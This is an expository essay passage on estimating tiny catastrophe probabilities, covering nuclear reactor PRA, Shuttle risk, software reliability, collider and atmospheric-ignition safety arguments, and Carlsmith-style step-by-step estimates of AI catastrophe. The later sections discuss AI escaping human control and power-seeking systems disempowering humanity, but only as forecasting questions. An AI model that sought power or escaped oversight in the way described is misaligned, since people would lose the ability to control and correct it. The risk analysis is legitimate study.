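The first full PRA of nuclear power began in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor. It took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the commission expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The study gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

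This probability was much higher than earlier estimates, but the study found that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

When the study came out, commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. A common rule puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of trials, so that record could only rule out rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 300 times lower than that limit, and all of the difference came from its fault trees, event trees and component data.

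The executive summary, the part most people read, didn't make this clear. Its charts, which counted only deaths soon after an accident, showed other accidents and natural disasters as about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. A later table estimated that a one-in-a-million accident would cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, or several thousand in total.

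Government officials made similar comparisons. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that poker odds are known precisely, while the study's probabilities were highly uncertain. A reference event can help people grasp how small a probability is, but it can also make the estimate look as reliable as the reference event's odds.

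### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's estimate of the core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

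Lewis and colleagues had found errors in both directions. The study's risk estimate was pushed up by ignoring operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and pushed down by poor treatment of common-cause failures. It might also have missed some accidents altogether, which would have lowered the estimate further. The reviewers were not convinced by its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the total, and they found the calculations so hard to follow that other experts could not review them properly.

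The group nonetheless considered fault trees and event trees sound, and wanted the commission to use them more. One member, Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience, which in 1978 was still on the order of 1 in 100 per year.

The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research arm, thought the review criticized the 1975 estimates too harshly. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the estimates were too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and were probably too pessimistic.

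In January 1979 the commission accepted the Lewis group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's overall estimate of accident risk reliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It told its staff they could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs or safety requirements, but not as the main basis for a decision.

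### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, thought it had closed.

US reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by that date was about 2 percent. The accident was therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, though one event was not enough to tell by how much.

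But the study had been right about the kind of accident to expect. Before 1975, regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error mattered more, and the accident involved all three. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of PRA, according to a commission notice in the Federal Register (1995).

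### Asking experts about the parts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next big assessment, usually called NUREG-1150, covered five plants and appeared in final form in 1990. It was partly a response to the Lewis review. The commission reported probability distributions as its main results instead of single best estimates, and used more detailed beta factors for common-cause failures.

Many of the inputs had little or no data behind them, so the project recruited seven panels of three to ten specialists. Nobody asked them for the probability of a meltdown. They answered narrower questions, such as how often the seals on a coolant pump fail and how much pressure a containment building can take. The procedure went roughly as follows:

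1. Specialists in decision analysis trained the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities, and warned them about overconfidence. The experts practiced on almanac questions, for which the trainers had the answers.
2. Project staff and outside researchers presented the evidence, and staff suggested ways to divide each question into smaller ones.
3. The experts spent between one and four months on their own analyses.
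4. They met to discuss their methods, but kept their actual estimates out of the discussion so that nobody would feel pressure to conform.
5. Interviewers then questioned the experts, nearly always one at a time, and recorded their estimates and reasons.
6. Staff combined the estimates, giving each expert equal weight, and the experts checked the write-up of their own answers.

*Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report that compares the plants, estimates each plant's yearly chance of core damage from failures inside the plant. The 5th and 95th percentiles of each estimate are between one and two orders of magnitude apart. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the median was around one in a million, but the 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000. The commission advised caution with any figure below 1 in 100,000, because accidents left out of the analysis could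 easily matter more than those in it.

These ranges are not obviously wider than the 1975 range, which was a factor of five in either direction and so also spans more than one order of magnitude. They also leave out some important disagreements. For one plant, a supporting study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated the risk of core damage from earthquakes twice, using two sets of expert estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur. One set gave a risk of about 1 in 13,000 per year and the other about 1 in 324,000, a 25-fold difference. The commission considered the two sets equally valid.

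The same study put the risk of core damage from fires at about 1 in 53,000 per year. That is more than a third of the 1975 estimate for core melts from all causes, so Lewis and colleagues had good reason to doubt that fires were negligible.

### Predictions and meltdowns

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the rate estimated in 1975, we would expect one core melt in that time. There have been five, in three accidents: one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Whether these melts refute the estimate depends on how you count them, for example by reactor or by accident.

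| What to count | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors that melted | 5 | 0.4% |
| Accidents | 3 | 8% |
| Accidents other than Chernobyl | 2 | 26% |

Critics of PRA can point to the first row, and some would add smaller fuel melts in early reactors. The later, lower predictions look even worse, because if the true rate were 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 0.1 percent.

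Defenders reply that the 1975 study examined two American reactors and its estimates were not meant to apply to Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a very different design. The United States has had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's predicted rate implies a 22 percent chance of at least one in that time. In a 2015 lecture quoted by Bartel, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said the study's frequencies were "more or less right."

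The first row is also misleading because the three Fukushima meltdowns it counts were not independent. One tsunami flooded the plant's backup power supplies, and all three reactors lost cooling as a result. This shared cause makes the record weaker evidence against the 1975 figure, but it is also a serious problem for any assessment of one reactor at a time.

The record fits a true rate a few times higher than the 1975 estimate, but it doesn't rule out the estimate being right for the reactors in the study. Either way, the study was far more accurate than the 1965 calculation. If the true rate was 1 in 4,000 per year, the upper end of the study's stated range, the expected number of core melts is exactly five.

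A different objection is that the estimate depends too much on who does the analysis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* compares Wolf Creek in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, two nuclear plants that share a standardized design. According to the plants' own assessments, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. Such a large gap between plants of the same design suggests that the analysts' assumptions differed, though differences in how the owners run the plants could explain part of it.

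### The Space Shuttle

NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s and, by Bartel's account, began to back away from them because the results were so uncertain. When the Space Shuttle started flying in 1981, people at NASA disagreed widely about its risk. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman interviewed engineers and managers for the presidential commission investigating the accident. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

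Earlier launches were already evidence against the lower number. About 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and Feynman thought that great care might bring this below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed rocket had to be much more reliable. They were inferring the probability from how safe the shuttle needed to be.

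NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39 percent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Few disputes over a small probability get such a clear answer, and this one did only because the engineers' figure, 1 in 100, was large enough to test in 135 flights.

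Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. Near the end of the shuttle program, NASA's safety analysts used a modern PRA to estimate the risk of earlier flights, and found that it had fallen from roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights to about 1 in 90 by the end as NASA fixed problems. If each of the 24 flights before Challenger carried a 1 in 10 risk, there was an 8 percent chance that all of them would return safely. But the analysts knew what had destroyed Challenger and Columbia, which made it easier to find the right risks, so their figure for the early flights isn't a fair measure of what anyone could have calculated in 1981.

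Both accidents came after warnings on earlier flights. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before the seals failed on Challenger. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing. Since the earlier flights had landed safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. Feynman saw the seal erosion as a sign of danger, because the seals were not designed to erode and nobody understood why they did.

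### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set a much lower target of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that could destroy an airliner. They based this number on past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Matching that record meant that all system faults together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally among them.

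For hardware, engineers can try to reach the target with backups. Two independent units that each fail about once in 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and a manufacturer can test for a rate of 1 in 32,000. As with the pumps, the calculation is only as reliable as the assumption that the units fail independently.

That assumption fails for software if both computers run the same program. A bug that stops one will stop the other when both receive the same input, so the beta factor for software faults is close to 100 percent.

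Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing can't establish such low failure rates either. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails less than once per billion hours on average, you would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 computers 342 years. If the program failed, programmers would fix the bug and have to start the test again.

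Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write different programs for the same task, in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A manufacturer could test a particular pair of programs for joint failures, but that would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

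Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayes' rule. Suppose you start with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate, and it runs for *t* hours without failing. Under their simplest assumptions, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50 percent chance of another 1,000. After 10,000 hours without a failure, which is more than a year, the chance of failure in the next hour is still about 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 times the target of one in a billion. After such a test, you could believe the target had been met only if you were nearly sure of it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that careful development and mathematical proof are also evidence, but saw no way to derive a probability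 that small from them.

Airliners are very safe, and a successful model can fly hundreds of millions of hours over its lifetime. But that safety record is available only after millions of passengers have taken the risk. Before approving an aircraft, regulators require a software development process that gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, rather than a measured failure rate for the software.

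### Ranking weaknesses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1979 advice to prefer comparisons to absolute values makes sense for the two backup pumps. If an engineer knows only that the beta factor is between 1 and 10 percent, the estimated rate of backup cooling failure can vary by a factor of about nine. But anywhere in that range, reducing shared failures is the priority, because halving them would cut the rate by at least 45 percent, while halving separate failures would cut it by at most 7 percent.

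NUREG-1150 ranks failures by how much the risk of core damage would fall if engineers made them rarer. It also ranks unknowns by how much they contribute to the uncertainty, which shows where more research would help.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. In 100,000 attempts to start the two pumps, both would fail about five times, but exactly one would fail about 190 times. Engineers can check those 190 cases for causes that might have disabled both pumps. The Lewis group recommended this kind of analysis for reactors, and the commission set up a program for it in 1979. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, much as one later did at Three Mile Island, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island's operators in time.

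Outside review also became part of the process. The 1987 first draft of NUREG-1150 drew about 800 pages of public comments and reports from three review committees. The project team then changed the analysis so much that a committee of the American Nuclear Society called the first draft obsolete, and the commission agreed. A second round of review took about a year and led to only modest changes.

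Reviewers are especially useful for finding what the analysts left out. Errors in the numbers affect a ranking less than a total, but a ranking can't include a danger nobody put in the tree. The 1975 study acknowledged that there was no way to prove it had considered every important accident, though its analysts thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the result significantly.

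## What if the argument behind a tiny number is wrong?

A risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming that its reasoning is correct. This assumption makes little difference for most risks, but when the probability is very small, it can matter more than everything in the calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much the assumption matters.

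Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

An expert's report supplies only P(X given A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so you put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000. Even if it is flawed, you still think the catastrophe is unlikely and give it a 1 in 1,000 chance. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been wrong.

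Doubt about an argument raises a tiny probability because almost any alternative figure would be higher. Likewise, it lowers a probability near 100 percent. It matters much less in the middle of the scale. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001 percent, but it moves a risk of 10 percent only to 10.001 percent.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning could be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10 percent chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

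### Theory, model and calculation

For an argument to be sound, its theory and model must be good enough for the purpose, and its calculations must be correct. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model of the asteroid's path (deciding, for example, whether to include the other planets) and then does the arithmetic. If arithmetic slips are independent of the rest,

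P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Ord and colleagues give examples of all three kinds of failure. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

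There are no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at other fields:

| Kind of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retracted biomedical papers | About 1 in 16,000 |
| The same, if all journals got the scrutiny of the top ones | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Wrong doses in hospital drug charts | 1 to 2 in 100 |
| Flawed statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11 in 100 |

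These rates are only a rough guide. Many of the flawed statistics were rounding or copying mistakes, which may not have changed any conclusion, while many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. Still, the table makes it hard to believe that a long scientific argument has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing an important error.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people feared it might destroy the planet. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. A negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

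Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that the collider could turn the Earth into strange matter only if four things were true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The reviewers considered each of these unlikely. They also had evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without turning the Moon into strange matter.

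The physicists made mistakes when they turned such evidence into numbers. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that the first version of the review claimed "a comfortable margin of error" for limits as weak as 1 in 10,000. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz separately put the risk below 1 in 50 million over RHIC's planned ten years, and concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million times as long, which would raise their limit to about 100 percent.

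After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the limits and based their case on physical theory. Kent says the US government had by then authorized the experiments, partly on the basis of the original version.

Kent stresses that the RHIC figures were upper limits and that the true risk could have been zero. But an upper limit is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the limit itself.

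Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a problem with treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to calculate a new limit on the rate of such catastrophes, which was meant to avoid this bias. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that their correction also contains a fundamental error, and that the Earth's age tells us nothing about the rate.

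By the time CERN, the European physics laboratory, was finishing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), attention had moved to black holes. The RHIC reviewers had dismissed that risk because gravity between colliding particles is extremely weak. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind such dismissals, because in some theories with extra dimensions gravity could become strong at the LHC's energies.

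*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) therefore argued that the LHC would be safe even if it could make black holes. A microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once. Even if it didn't, cosmic rays would have been making the same kind of black hole for billions of years, because the Earth has already had about 100,000 times as many collisions of this energy as the LHC was designed to produce. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, unlike one made in a collider, so the review also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such a black hole and still exist.

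The reviewers gave no probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That may be fair if the physics is right, but it is hard to defend as an overall probability. Even if the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁶ to keep the overall probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

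Ord and colleagues thought the LHC safety review was thorough but should not be treated as final. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They said nobody had made a case for a number that low, but they didn't make a case for a higher one either, and whether the risk was acceptable depends on that number. The LHC has since run for years without harm, which we would expect whether the risk was one in a million or zero.

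### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing heat that would make more nitrogen fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that this was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not rule it out completely before the first test in July 1945 (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

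In a secret report the following year, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin dealt with the missing data by assuming that the nuclei fuse very easily. They found that hot air would still lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

Bethe (1946) argued in public that the result did not go beyond existing knowledge, since the energies involved were below those that physicists normally studied in the laboratory. Even with the strongest possible unknown effect at low energies, the reaction would fall many powers of ten short of sustaining itself. An estimate of how likely the argument is to fail should therefore count only mistakes big enough to close that gap. The Castle Bravo designers were wrong by a factor of two to four, which was enough to spread fallout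 over inhabited islands but would not have threatened Bethe's conclusion. The 1946 report did mention a "distant" possibility that burning could spread in some more complicated way, and it called for further work.

The best-known number in this story, three in a million, may not have come from any calculation. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had run the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In the passage, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck added that "calculation proved the figures slightly less."

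When a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible." When Kent asked about it in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head." Kent found nothing in the 1946 report that could have produced the figure. But he thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton seems never to have corrected Buck's article.

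Bethe's "impossible" refers to P(X given A), so it is compatible with a small overall probability in 1945, before the key reaction had been measured, and a much smaller one after the Oak Ridge experiments. Three in a million might have been a reasonable allowance for an undiscovered mistake, but there is no evidence that Compton arrived at it that way.

In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant," the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a news report on the proposal, gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck published. Tegmark estimated a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would escape control. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's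 A-bomb tests*, he hoped that a standard method agreed by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures.

Bethe could calculate a safety margin because he had a well-tested theory of how nuclei react. No comparable theory exists for how an AI much more capable than people would behave, and Axios wrote in September 2026 that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Argument error therefore matters a great deal for a Compton constant, whether the estimate is high or low. If a 90 percent estimate had an even chance of resting on flawed reasoning, and the risk were 10 percent in that case, the overall figure would be 50 percent.

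### Is there a minimum credible probability?

There is some case for a rule that nobody should give any disaster less than, for example, a 1 percent chance. The Good Judgment Project's most confident forecasters and NASA's shuttle managers were all far too sure of themselves. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* adds that scientists routinely ignore hypotheses with a 1 percent chance of being right, because research would slow down if they didn't. That habit is dangerous when the hypothesis is that an experiment will destroy the world. The rule would at least stop people from using an impressive calculation to dismiss a danger.

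But the rule confuses the chance that an argument is wrong with the chance that the disaster happens. If an argument for safety is wrong, the probability of disaster, P(X given not-A), is close to your prior, the probability you would have assigned without the argument. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, and changes only the risk if the argument is flawed.

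| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Even if a flaw made the disaster certain, the overall risk would be only 0.1 percent. To get to 1 percent, you would need something like a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed and a 10 percent chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Those numbers may be reasonable for some risks, but they can't be for all of them. Someone who gives each of 300 independent disasters a 1 percent chance this century must accept a 95 percent chance that at least one will happen, and could raise that figure just by imagining more disasters.

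A lower floor, such as one in a million, has the same problem. Ord and colleagues note that if nobody could correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, nobody could run a lottery. The floor could be limited to unprecedented disasters, which are less well understood than lotteries, but it would still apply equally to disasters with a plausible mechanism and those with none. For example, there is no known way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and they point out that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

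Jaffe and colleagues made a related point about strangelets. Critics could get around the evidence from the Moon by assuming, for instance, that strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei. Such an assumption weakens the evidence for safety, but it doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely than it was before anyone looked at the Moon.

For AI, most of the disagreement is about the prior. Take the 1 in 30 million that the public gave for extinction in the XPT's follow-up survey. A person who would put the risk at 1 percent without any reassuring argument could get down to that figure only with an argument that had less than a 1 in 300,000 chance of being flawed. A person who started at one in a million would need an argument with less than a 1 in 30 chance of being flawed, which is much easier to find. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says that worries about taking tiny probabilities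 too seriously are beside the point for AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply to someone who accepts those claims, but it won't move someone whose prior is one in a million. (Whether a tiny chance of an enormous loss should change a decision is a separate question.)

### When a second argument helps

A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the risk, because the catastrophe is then more likely only if both arguments are flawed. The arithmetic is the same as for a reactor with two backup pumps. In this table, each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The risk is one in a billion if at least one argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if both are flawed.

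| Arguments for safety | Chance that all are flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two, with every flaw shared | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two, with 5% of flaws shared | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 19 million |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

Arguments that look separate often share assumptions. At RHIC, the reviewers had a theoretical case and evidence from cosmic rays. Kent warns that these were not independent, because physicists needed theory to work out what cosmic rays would have done to the Moon. In 1946, Bethe noted that if nitrogen or oxygen burned easily, the stars would already have used them up, but he called this only supplementary evidence because estimates of the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

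When two arguments share an assumption, the main question is whether a mistake that defeats one would also defeat the other. Sometimes the shared assumption makes the case stronger. A black hole that failed to evaporate could pass through the Earth unnoticed only if it was electrically neutral, since the Earth would stop a charged one. Ellis and colleagues explain that a black hole would lose its charge by much the same physics that would make it evaporate. If that physics is wrong, the black hole probably stays charged, and the Earth's long survival counts as evidence that it is harmless.

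Someone might argue, for example, that AI catastrophe is unlikely because very capable AI is decades away and because companies will have time to fix problems as they appear. Both arguments assume progress will be slow, so rapid progress could undermine both at once.

Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, which catches arithmetic errors but not a false theory that everyone believes. To find deeper mistakes, they suggest that one team assess the risk objectively while another argues that the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's work over several rounds.

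## Can an AI catastrophe be estimated step by step?

Engineers had too few reactor meltdowns to estimate their frequency directly, so they split the accident into smaller failures and combined these in fault trees. An AI catastrophe can also be split into steps that must all happen, so that people estimate each step instead of the whole. Forecasters call this decomposition. For a chain of three steps,

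P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The formula is always true, but it helps only if people judge the steps better than the whole. An engineer can look up how often pumps fail, but nobody has such records for the steps toward an AI catastrophe, so the probability given for each step is still someone's degree of belief.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known step-by-step estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that what he calls APS systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

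| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
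| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and called it "highly-unstable." In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, without giving new numbers for the steps. Modest increases in the first five probabilities, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, would double the total.

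Because people could lose power permanently without mass deaths, his estimate can't be compared directly with the XPT's forecasts of catastrophe.

### Finding the disagreement

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a dozen reviewers for their own estimates. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave 65 percent. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters about the same steps, and their median answers from May 2023 are also in the table.

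| Step | Thorstad | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 75% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 20% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 0.1% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the steps | 0.00002% | 0.2% | 5% | 44% |
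| Overall estimate given | 0.00002% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's. They nearly agree about whether APS systems will be possible by 2070, so arguing about when advanced AI will arrive would barely narrow the gap. Most of it comes from the difficulty of building safe systems, where their answers differ by a factor of 750, and from disempowerment, where they differ by a factor of 190. The other four steps together account for a factor of only about 14.

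Thorstad (2026) explains some of his skepticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The argument for AI risk relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which is roughly that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. He argues that none of the leading defenses of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. But a weak argument for a claim is not by itself evidence that the claim is false. An estimate as low as 0.1 percent would also require a very low prior or reasons to expect that safe systems will be easy to build.

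The superforecasters were closer to Carlsmith than their overall estimate suggests. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four steps gives about a 10 percent chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with his 14 percent. He and the superforecasters mainly disagreed about what happens after that. The superforecasters gave only a 40 percent chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. That is at least partly an ethical question, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't help much in answering it.

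### Does the chain make the answer too small?

When forecasters estimate each step's probability, they have to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. This is hard, and people who don't adjust enough will get an overall probability that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called mistakes of this kind the "multiple stage fallacy."

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and the chance of each depends on whether governments and companies respond competently. Each step has a 10 percent chance if they do and a 90 percent chance if they don't, and you think the two cases are equally likely. Each step on its own then has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying these gives about 3 percent for all five. The correct answer is about 30 percent. Once one step has happened, the response is probably incompetent, so the next step has an 82 percent chance and the later ones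 about 90 percent. Multiplying the 50 percent figures makes the same mistake as treating two backup pumps as independent when the same crew maintains both.

Carlsmith's chain may well have a shared cause like this. He doubts that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage partly because smaller accidents, or "warning shots," would alert people first. Kokotajlo objected that much of the optimism about the chain depends on such warnings, and that there are many ways suitable ones could fail to occur. If people ignore the early warnings, they may ignore the later ones too. Soares, who expected an incompetent response, gave a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, assuming that APS systems were possible and that safe ones were much harder to build.

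Long chains can also give estimates that are too low if people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 90 percent can't give a ten-step chain more than about 35 percent, or a twenty-step chain more than about 12 percent, even if every step is nearly certain.

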